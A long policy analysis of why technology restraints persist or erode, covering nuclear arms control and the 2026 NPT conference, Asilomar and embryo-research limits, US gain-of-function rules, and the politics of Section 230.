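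FAS estimates that the deployed US and Russian arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity. That is unlikely, because it would be expensive and would leave commanders with fewer options. FAS expects smaller, more gradual increases, but says that without inspections or data each side will tend to plan for the worst.

### Why the parties split

Researchers agree that the parties have moved apart on arms control, but not on why. DeLaet and Scott (2006) found that Senate votes on arms control treaties from 1960 to 2001 became more polarized after the Cold War. Friedrichs and Tama (2022), in *Polarization and US foreign policy*, cite this study among the research showing that presidents now use treaties less because they struggle to win two-thirds majorities. They also caution that Democrats and Republicans in Congress still vote together on foreign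 policy surprisingly often.

The journal issue that Friedrichs and Tama introduce includes a comparison of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. For each decision, the study records whether four conditions held:

- The president was a Republican.
- Conservative Republicans were strong in the Senate.
- The treaty was lopsided, either because it favored a rival, left out a major power or faced clear violations.
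- The Cold War was over.

It then looks for combinations of conditions that always occurred with the same result. The United States rejected or left a treaty in nine of the 24 cases, and two combinations account for most of them. In the first, a Democratic president backed a treaty that looked lopsided, such as the test ban, which China and Russia had not ratified. In the second, a Republican president was in office while the Senate had a strong conservative group, as when Trump left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights.

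The method accounts for 21 of the 24 decisions. The other three (START I, SORT and George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty) shared the same conditions, but the United States joined the first two and left the third. The study also leaves out every year in which a president chose to stay in a treaty, so it cannot explain why no president has left the NPT.

Two of the four conditions concern American politics, and partisan sorting is a large part of any explanation. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, argued in *Bye-Bye Bipartisanship* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) that Republicans began turning away from arms control around the time of George H. W. Bush's defeat in 1992. He blamed safe seats, where politicians fear a primary challenger more than the other party.

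Party platforms show that the disagreement began much earlier. The Alexander Hamilton Society essay *Nuclear Fission*, by Daniel Gottesman, examines every platform since 1948 and finds broad agreement until 1962. The parties then split over nuclear spending in the 1960s, and over the test ban and missile defense in the 1970s and 1980s. None of these disputes has been resolved. Gottesman argues that each arose after a crisis that made the country look weak, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis or the end of the Vietnam War. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only three crises and five disputes. But the platforms do show that the parties disagreed about nuclear policy for decades while their senators kept approving treaties together.

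*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control*, an article that the Foreign Policy Research Institute published in summary, uses historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions to argue that ideology does not fully explain the opposition to New START. It gives more weight to polarization and elections. Obama held the vote in December 2010, after the midterm elections, which made it safer for a few moderate Republicans to support him.

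The two motives are difficult to separate. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a senator who distrusts Russia and a senator who wants to deny the president a victory can behave the same way, so their motives cannot be identified from voting records alone. Few voters were pushing senators either way. In a Pew survey that December, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

The end of the Cold War is a fairly weak explanation for the breakdown of cross-party agreement on arms control. Losing a shared enemy may have made arms control seem less urgent, but treaties signed by Republican presidents still passed easily. The Senate approved START II by 87 to 4 in 1996 and SORT unanimously in 2003.

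Russian violations mattered, but Democrats and Republicans reacted to them differently. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had broken the INF Treaty with a banned missile, and America's NATO allies later agreed. Obama stayed in the treaty and tried to get Russia to comply, while Trump withdrew in 2019. Russian conduct did more damage to New START, because a Senate that had once demanded strong verification was unlikely to approve a successor while Russia was refusing inspections.

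China's arsenal was too small to explain the votes of 1999 and 2010, but it is relevant to what happened in 2026. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended preparing to expand American nuclear forces, and in 2024 a Biden official said an increase might become necessary. The parties were starting to agree that the old limits were no longer suitable.

Sorting probably best explains the Senate votes, while Russia and China account for more of the failure to negotiate a successor. Neither explanation fully accounts for the unanswered Russian offer. Accepting it would not have required a Senate vote, and Trump told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

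The NPT avoided much of this pressure because it mainly restricts other countries and has no expiry date. Limits on American weapons had to go back to the Senate every decade or so. The requirement for a two-thirds vote, often described as protection for treaties, mostly made these limits harder to renew, and a president could still withdraw without the Senate's consent.

### The 2026 review conference

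NPT members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 meeting in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under inspection.

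One reading is that the norm against nuclear weapons is eroding. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's bargain has also weakened. The two largest nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but they now have no binding limits on their long-range weapons. Iran had accepted inspections, but two nuclear-armed states bombed its inspected sites. Other governments could conclude that staying in the treaty offers little protection.

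The other reading is that members deadlocked over the Middle East. They stressed their general support for the treaty throughout the conference, and their sharpest dispute was over Iran. The 2015 conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal, stemming from the 1995 promise, for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But the 2022 conference broke down over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, so the Middle East does not explain every failure.

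A review conference that ends without a final declaration is also weak evidence that the treaty is in decline. The conferences work by consensus, so any member can block a declaration, and only four of the eleven held since 1975 have ended with a full agreed one. The 2005 conference also failed, and no member left the treaty because of it. Members' actions on weapons and inspections are a better measure, and so far only North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, has left.

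Iran could become the second country to leave the treaty. In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers were pushing to speed up a withdrawal bill, and many argued that membership brought only losses (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). In November, the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee had said parliament would pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided. Iranian politicians have made this threat before without acting on it. If Iran does leave, much will depend on how its neighbors respond. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible.

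## Limits on biological research: Asilomar, the 14-day rule and annual funding bans

Limits on biological research depend heavily on scientists' cooperation and on the bodies that fund or license their work, because nobody could inspect every laboratory that grows bacteria or embryos. In 1974 scientists voluntarily stopped some gene-splicing experiments, and the next year, at Asilomar, they agreed on precautions for resuming them. A British law of 1990 bars research on human embryos more than 14 days old. Every year since 1996, Congress has renewed a ban on federal money for research that destroys embryos. American policy on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous has changed under every president since 2014.

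The rules on gene splicing and pathogens exist to prevent accidents, whereas the embryo rules exist because many people think it is wrong to experiment on an embryo at all, or past a certain age. Showing that the research is safe cannot settle that dispute.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 a simpler technique had made such work possible in many laboratories.

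In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but historians know of nobody who broke the pause. The signatories included some of the scientists who most wanted to do the experiments, and they expected the pause to be short.

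About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They ended the pause for most work and agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

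The first people to challenge the rules thought they were too weak. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at its universities. It let them proceed in early 1977, after a panel of local residents recommended extra safeguards. Members of Congress introduced bills that year to put the rules into law and extend them to private companies. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

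Meanwhile, the evidence was reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and an NIH experiment found that a mouse tumor virus was far less infectious when bacteria carried its genes than in its natural form. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no advance approval. The issue did not become partisan under Presidents Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter or Ronald Reagan.

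Scientists could end this restraint in stages because experiments could measure much of the risk. The organizers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety, which biologists knew how to study.

### How Britain arrived at 14 days

*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes a range of views on embryo research. Some people hold that an embryo has the same moral status as anyone else, while others see a collection of cells that needs no special protection. Many are in between and think that an embryo gains moral status as it develops. This middle view allows some early research but does not identify a day on which research should stop.

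The question became urgent in 1978 with the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. In 1979 a US government advisory board proposed that researchers keep embryos alive for no more than 14 days. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, scientists at the time found it hard to keep embryos alive in the laboratory at all, so 14 days seemed more than enough.

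Britain's government set up its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It took evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority for IVF and embryo research, with a limit of 14 days, just before a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet an individual. The limit was also easy to check, and Warnock later remarked that everyone could count to fourteen.

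Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for that purpose. Parliament was more hostile. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, proposed a bill to ban the research. On 15 February 1985, MPs received petitions in favor of a ban, one with more than 3,000 signatures (Hansard, 1985), and voted for Powell's bill by 238 to 66 at its first main stage. It failed only because its opponents used up the time available for debate.

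Five years later the Commons voted the other way. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) traces much of the change to a campaign that scientists began after the hostile reaction to Warnock's report. PGD, or preimplantation genetic diagnosis, means testing an IVF embryo for inherited disease before placing it in the womb. Powell hated embryo research but approved of this test, which split opponents of the research. Campaigners then stressed that the test could not be developed without embryo research. Powell demanded evidence that anyone was working on it, and work on it increased from 1986.

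Scientists had also started to regulate themselves through a voluntary licensing body, which the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up in 1985. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, told MPs in April 1990 that there was still no law on embryo research and that scientists could legally try to clone people or create human-animal hybrids. According to Hansard, he said their sense of responsibility and the voluntary guidelines had kept them from doing so. Opponents of embryo research therefore had a reason to prefer a legal limit to no law at all if they could not get a ban.

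The government drafted two versions of the key clause, one allowing licensed research and one forbidding it. Members of both houses had a free vote, with no instructions from their parties. Clarke argued for research but said the government had no collective position. The Lords chose the version that allowed research. On 23 April the Commons rejected a ban by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote* by The Christian Institute, a campaign group.

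Five days before the Commons vote, a team led by Robert Winston at London's Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancy after genetic testing of an embryo. Winston thought this had decisively changed MPs' minds. The announcement may have helped, but the Lords had already voted for research before it was made.

Because the vote was free, no party won or lost. Frances Lee found in her research on the US Senate that issues divide the parties more once a president champions them, and British party leaders avoided this by leaving the decision to individual members. In another conscience vote in December 2000, MPs widened the permitted purposes of research to include serious disease, according to The Christian Institute's *Human Cloning vote*. Parliament revised the act again in 2008. The 14-day limit stayed the same through these revisions and the changes of government in 1997, 2010 and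 2024.

A free vote alone does not make a settlement more likely. In 1985 MPs also voted without party instructions, and a large majority of those present supported a ban.

### When laboratories reached the limit

In 1990 scientists could not yet do what the 14-day limit prohibited, so opponents of embryo research gained a legal boundary and researchers lost no experiment they could already do. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, takes this as a reason to doubt that the rule was ever a moral constraint. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Smajdor suggests it may have been only a "pragmatic symbol" of what the public would accept.

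The position changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. Researchers in Britain must now by law destroy embryos at day 14, even when they could keep them alive longer. They want to study the next two weeks, when the body plan forms, organs begin to develop and some causes of miscarriage and birth defects may arise. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its blanket ban on growing embryos past 14 days. Two years later the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days.

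Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), reached a similar conclusion in November 2024. Its chief executive explained the reasoning in a speech, *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*. The HFEA accepted that scientists had more to learn from the first 14 days, but thought later research would produce different insights. It also argued that if the law allows research on embryos, scientists should learn as much as possible from each one. Researchers would have to justify every extra day up to 28, and there would still be an upper limit.

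The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, began the largest review of the 14-day rule since Parliament adopted it. Many participants in an earlier dialogue had favored some extension, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research. For the new review, 135 people joined community discussions, many of them from groups that rarely take part in medical research. The council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes the next stage, in which more than 100 people from across the country spent 25 hours over six sessions learning about the subject, considering fictional future scenarios and discussing what the rules should be.

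The House of Lords debated fertility law on 4 June 2026 (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ruth Deech, a former head of the HFEA, proposed letting ministers extend the 14-day limit by statutory instrument, an order that Parliament can approve or reject but normally cannot amend. This would make the limit easier to update, but also easier for any later government to change. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had children after IVF, opposed any extension. She accepted that research up to 28 days might lead to treatments, but thought the point at which an embryo becomes an individual mattered morally.

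Most speakers focused on other matters, such as online clinics, surrogacy and the cost of treatment. The regulator, the HFEA, asked in its briefing *House of Lords debate* (2026) for stronger patient protection and the power to fine clinics, and said the embryo's special status should remain a guiding principle. The minister said the government had no time to reform the act in the current session. No party was defending the 14-day limit against another, and it stayed in place mainly because parliamentary time was short.

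On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a new legal limit of 30 days, which would let scientists study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Each project would also have its own shorter limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the license. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, welcomed the proposal in comments to the Science Media Centre. Smajdor objected that the public had heard about the benefits from the scientists who stood to gain, and that similar promises about stem cell cures had been exaggerated.

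If Parliament agreed, the old pattern would partly return, because 30 days is again beyond what anyone has achieved with a human embryo. Most of the restriction would come from limits on individual projects, which are harder for outsiders to check than a single number. In Hall's terms, the change would alter a setting and add an instrument but keep the goal of allowing research within limits. People who think the 14th day has moral significance would disagree, because they see the number as an expression of the goal.

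A bright-line limit can also fail to cover new technology. Researchers can now use stem cells to build structures that resemble early embryos. No fertilization takes place, so there is no obvious day from which to start counting. These models fall outside the 1990 act. Scientists adopted a voluntary code for them in 2024, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants a separate legal regime. It warns that treating the models as embryos could halt the research, as a similar legal interpretation has effectively done in Australia.

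### Bans that Congress renews every year

The United States has no national law on how long scientists may grow an embryo. Congress has restricted federal money instead. In 1994 an expert panel advised the NIH to fund some embryo research, but Republicans won control of both houses that November. Two Republican representatives, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, then added a condition to the health department's funding. It bars the department from paying to create embryos for research, or paying for research that destroys embryos or exposes them to more than limited risk. President Bill Clinton signed it in January 1996 as part of a temporary spending act, a few weeks after a long government shutdown.

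The Dickey-Wicker amendment lapses unless Congress renews it in each year's spending law, and Congress has always renewed it. Democrats kept it in 2009–10 and 2021–22, when they held the presidency and both houses. A member who wanted to remove it would have had to start a fight about embryos in a bill that had to pass to keep the government running.

The wording of the Dickey-Wicker amendment has stayed much the same, but its practical effect has changed. In 1998 researchers destroyed human embryos to isolate stem cells from them, using private money, which the amendment has never covered. The next year the health department's lawyers decided that the ban did not cover later research on the cells, because the cells were not embryos. In 2001 George W. Bush limited funding to cell lines that already existed, and in 2009 Barack Obama lifted that restriction. A federal judge blocked the funding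 in 2010 on the ground that it violated the amendment, but an appeals court sided with the government. The amendment survived several changes of party partly because presidents could interpret it to suit their own policies.

The ban on heritable embryo editing has left less room for interpretation. Gene-editing tools can change an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. Chinese scientists reported the first attempt on human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies. Congress responded that December by barring the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear clinical trials of new treatments, from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an embryo altered in this way. The FDA must treat such applications as never received. The wording also blocks a technique that Britain had legalized earlier that year for preventing inherited mitochondrial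 disease. In 2017 the FDA told John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who wanted to test the technique in American trials, that the ban kept it from considering his application.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Despite the outcry, the House subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget left the annual funding ban on human embryo gene editing out of its draft bill the following May, soon after Democrats took control of the House. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* reports that Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, proposed restoring the ban when the draft reached the full Appropriations Committee in June. The committee agreed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. It then approved the whole bill by 29 to 21 along party lines.

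The members gave different reasons. Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said he had been torn but now saw the ban as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy took up the issue. Nita Lowey, the committee's Democratic chair, also accepted it, although she had disliked that Congress first added it without debate and thought it denied each application a hearing on its merits. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer, spoke about the hope of removing such a mutation from a family. Jeff Fortenberry, a Republican whose daughter was born with heart defects, argued that medical progress needed ethical limits.

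Bishop's safeguard was meant to be temporary, but Congress has still not passed a separate law on embryo editing. It kept the ban in later spending acts, including the one for fiscal 2026, which Donald Trump signed in November 2025. When Congress misses its October deadline for new spending laws, it passes stopgap measures that usually carry the old conditions forward, so such conditions rarely lapse by accident. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to research embryo editing. If they or others develop a method that looks safe, the ban will still keep it out of American trials.

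### Experiments on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research here means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so that they could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work could show which natural strains to watch, while critics said an accident could start a pandemic. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

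In 2014 government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists to pause work already under way. The pause continued through the change of president in January 2017. The NIH ended it that December, after the health department set up a panel to review such projects before they were funded.

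This resembled the recombinant DNA episode, with a pause, an expert study and then graded oversight. But this time the government had imposed the pause, and scientists were divided over it. Some had campaigned for tighter limits in 2014, while others had organized to defend the research. Experiments had partly settled the dispute among biologists in the 1970s, but they could not settle this one because the main worry was a rare accident with enormous consequences, and years without one are weak evidence about how likely it is.

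The pandemic turned a dispute among specialists over gain-of-function research into a partisan one. The NIH had given grants to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. At Senate hearings in 2021 Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it, and whether he was right depended largely on how one defined the term. Nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. Fauci had become the public face of pandemic restrictions that many Republicans resented, so people's views of the research became tied to their views of him.

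The parties still agreed on some restrictions. In December 2022 a Democratic Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. In May 2024 the Biden administration suspended EcoHealth's funding after both Democrats and Republicans criticized the group at a House hearing.

Also in May 2024, the Biden White House published a broader policy requiring universities and funders to identify risky experiments and plan how to reduce the danger. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days. Agencies were to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until then, and to end funding for it altogether in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy.

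Republican opposition to this research has led to tighter restrictions, whereas in arms control the party turned against the limits. Every administration since 2014 has accepted that the research needs special restraint, but the rules have changed each time. Laboratories can't easily plan around rules that a president may replace the day before they take effect, and the current ones rest only on an executive order.

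### Cheap limits and costly ones

| Restraint | Who made it | Who defended it | What tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause and guidelines | Scientists, then the NIH | Biologists who preferred guidelines to a statute | Local protests, bills in Congress, new safety data | The NIH relaxed the rules as the estimated risk fell |
| 14-day limit | Parliament, on free votes | The regulator, most scientists, members of all parties | Laboratories that could reach day 14 | Still law, though the regulator wants 28 days |
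| US embryo funding bans | Congress, in spending acts | Opponents of embryo research, and members avoiding a fight | Stem cells, a lawsuit, the 2019 committee vote | Congress renews them each year |
| Gain-of-function rules | Presidents and agencies | Biosecurity experts, later many Republicans | The pandemic | Each administration has rewritten them |

Smajdor's objection is a strong one against the 14-day limit, because serious pressure to change the limit came only after 2016, when it began to restrict scientists' work. But the limit has lasted a decade since then, and even those who want to extend it want to keep a legal maximum. By 2016 Britain also had a regulator and many years of experience with licensed research, which scientists could cite when asking for more time. A limit that restricts little research at first may give institutions time to develop before they face difficult decisions.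 One case is weak evidence for this, however, and nobody knows whether Parliament would have kept the limit if it had blocked promising research from the start.

Dickey-Wicker is harder to explain as a promise that imposed little burden. It came just after experts had recommended funding some of the research it banned, and it has kept the NIH out of much of the science behind IVF. But the people who bear that burden are scattered. Scientists could turn to private or state money, and most infertile couples don't know that a clause in a spending bill affects their treatment. The 1999 stem cell ruling reduced the burden further by exempting the research that had the most prominent supporters. So the size of the burden matters, but so do who bears it and whether those people can organize.

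Lowey's complaint about the editing ban applies to most funding conditions of this kind. Congress adds them to bills that run to hundreds of pages, and members rarely vote on them separately. Their yearly expiry should force a yearly decision, but staff copy last year's text into the new bill, and anyone who wants to remove a clause has to object. The 2019 committee meeting did include a real discussion, in which members of both parties gave personal reasons, but only because Bishop had left the clause out.

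Ordinary statutes can also freeze policy. The British limit has had far more public debate than either American ban, but in June 2026 ministers had no time to reconsider it. Parliament did, however, create an expert regulator that could gather evidence and press for a change. The FDA cannot do the same for embryo editing, because the clause stops it from considering an application.

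## Internet liability: Section 230 and its European counterpart

Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, has been in force since 1996, through five changes of party in the White House. Unlike the embryo funding bans, it needs no yearly renewal. Both main candidates in the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, said it should be revoked. As a liability shield, it restrains courts and state legislatures, whereas the nuclear treaties and the embryo rules restrain the people who use a technology.

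### The ruling that punished moderation

In the early 1990s American courts had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookstore. A newspaper is a publisher, responsible for any libel it prints, even in a reader's letter, while a bookstore is a distributor, responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not screen its users' posts, as a distributor.

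In 1995 a New York court reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a rival service. An anonymous user of a Prodigy message board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm, whose founders later pleaded guilty to fraud, sued for libel. The judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it advertised that it controlled what users posted, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *HR 117* (2026).

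Together, the two rulings gave services a reason to leave everything up, because a service that removed some posts became responsible for all the others. Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote an amendment to end this penalty. The House adopted it 420 to 4 in August 1995. It became part of the Communications Decency Act, which Bill Clinton signed within a larger telecommunications law on 8 February 1996.

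Most of the attention went to another part of the act, which made it a crime to let minors see indecent material online. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down those restrictions for violating free speech. Section 230, which nobody had challenged, stayed in force.

### What the statute protects

The main clause of Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Suppose a Facebook user falsely writes that a local dentist drills healthy teeth for the money. The dentist can sue the user but not Facebook. If Facebook deletes the post, the user generally cannot sue Facebook for that. The dentist could sue Facebook if its own staff had written the accusation.

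Section 230 has never protected platforms from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, such as those over copyright. Its text did not make clear whether the old rule for distributors survived. Under that rule, Facebook could be liable if it ignored the dentist's complaint about the post, as a bookstore could be if it knew what it was selling.

In November 1997, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 protected a service even if it had ignored a warning about a post. An anonymous AOL user had posted notices claiming that Kenneth Zeran was selling merchandise that celebrated the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly, then sued it for failing to remove the posts promptly. The court held that distributor liability was only one kind of publisher liability, so Section 230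 barred the suit. The judges reasoned that otherwise every complaint would force a service to choose between deleting the post and risking a lawsuit. Other courts followed the ruling.

### Why it lasted

Few people noticed Section 230 when it passed. Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law at Santa Clara University who defends it, recalls in Techdirt's *Reflections On Section 230's Past, Present, And Future On Its 30th Anniversary* (2026) that internet executives did not celebrate because they feared going to prison under the rest of the act. AOL had helped shape the wording, but Google and Facebook did not exist yet.

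Dick Gephardt, who led the House Democrats in 1996, told The Washington Times (2026) that he had backed Section 230 because technology companies warned that America would never have an internet economy without it. Review sites, video platforms and social networks then grew up around the rule, building their businesses on other people's posts. Section 230 fits policy feedback theory better than any of the safety rules do. The companies that gained from it were few and increasingly rich, while the people who lost, such as Zeran, were scattered and usually learned about the law only after someone had harmed them. Repeal also had to get past the usual veto players, including any 41 senators who chose to block it.

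Much of Section 230's reach comes from the courts, which extended its protection well beyond libel, to harassment, fraud and the sale of illegal drugs. More than 1,700 cases have cited the law, by Goldman's count. Congress could have stopped this at any time by amending one sentence, but for two decades neither party had much reason to, since voters liked the services and few politicians thought about the law.

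### Opposite complaints

Congress first narrowed Section 230 in 2018. The classified advertising site Backpage had carried advertisements for sex, some of them offering children, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that Section 230 protected it from a suit by victims. The new law, known as FOSTA, lets victims and state prosecutors pursue sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. It passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Wyden, by then a senator, was one of the two who voted against it.

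FOSTA's effects were mixed. Federal agents had seized Backpage under older laws a few days before Trump signed it, and GAO reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new federal offense only once. But Craigslist, a much larger site, closed its personal ads to avoid the risk of lawsuits over them.

By 2020 Democrats objected that Section 230 let platforms leave up harassment, lies and material dangerous to children, while Republicans objected that it let them take down conservative opinions. In January of that year Biden told *The New York Times* that the law should be revoked immediately. In May Trump signed an executive order seeking a narrower reading of it, two days after Twitter attached a fact-check label to his posts. Biden revoked the order a year later. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him.

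This is an unusual form of partisan sorting, because the parties agreed that the law was wrong but disagreed about why it should change. It is also the reverse of the agreements Sunstein described, in which people with different beliefs support the same rule. People's different reasons matter more when they want to replace a rule than when they want to keep it, because they have to agree on what the new rule should do.

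### A bad law with no agreed replacement

In December 2025 Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a Senate bill to repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law. It had five sponsors from each party. The sponsors gave their reasons in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), a press release from Durbin's office. Durbin wanted companies to face lawsuits over the exploitation of children. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to stop companies from using Section 230 to "censor conservative voices".

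Two days earlier the Wyoming Republican Harriet Hageman had introduced a separate sunset bill in the House. According to *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), she wanted the liability shield to cover only the removal of unlawful material. A platform that deleted cruel but legal posts would lose that protection. Some Democrats want platforms to remove more such posts, so a replacement that satisfied Hageman would worsen the problem they want to fix.

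A simple example reproduces the deadlock. Suppose a Senate has 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, and each party's members agree on how to rank three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Allow suits over harmful posts left up | Present law | Limit the removal of legal posts |
| Republicans | Limit the removal of legal posts | Present law | Allow suits over harmful posts left up |

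Neither proposal can get 60 votes in the Senate, so the current law stays in force although it is nobody's first choice. Republicans faced a similar problem in 2017, when they agreed on repealing the Affordable Care Act but not on what should replace it.

With a sunset clause, failure to agree on a new law would end the liability shield instead of leaving it in place. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said the bill would make the companies "negotiate sensible reforms now" or lose their immunity. But a deadline produces a replacement only if there is a version both parties prefer to having no law. If there isn't, Congress will either let the shield lapse or renew the old text at the last minute, as it does with spending conditions.

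The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had once called for full repeal, said that repeal or a sunset would lead platforms to censor more to avoid lawsuits. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "preposterous" to treat the law as untouchable. The reporter Cristiano Lima-Strong found little or no sign of agreement on how to change it (*Transcript*, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026), Graham's bill was waiting for Cruz's committee to take it up for amendment and a vote.

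Goldman believes a repeal bill would pass either house by an overwhelming margin if leaders scheduled a vote, because no powerful group still defends the law in public. The hearing is some evidence against this, since most of the senators who criticized Section 230 stopped short of supporting repeal. Blumenthal gave another reason for doubt when he said that technology executives claim to favor reform while their lobbyists fight it in private.

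### Narrower bills on children

The parties find it easier to agree when a bill concerns children or material that is already illegal. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz wrote with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including ones made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid complaint. Cruz stressed that the act does not amend Section 230, although according to Goldman it appears to override the shield for those images.

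On 5 August 2026 Cruz's committee approved four more bills by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The best known, the Kids Online Safety Act, would give platforms a legal duty to protect minors from harms that a careful company could predict. The others covered parents' control of chatbot accounts; advertising and data retention in chatbots that children use; and a study of AI toys. A fifth bill, on age checks for pornography sites, split the committee 15 to 13 along party lines.

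Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *Kids Online Safety Act advances in US Senate with duty-of-care provision*, described the vote on the act as unanimous. But Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, said the same day that he feared the government could use it against LGBTQ+ young people (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). This is a version of the general dispute, because a duty to prevent harm requires someone to decide which speech is harmful.

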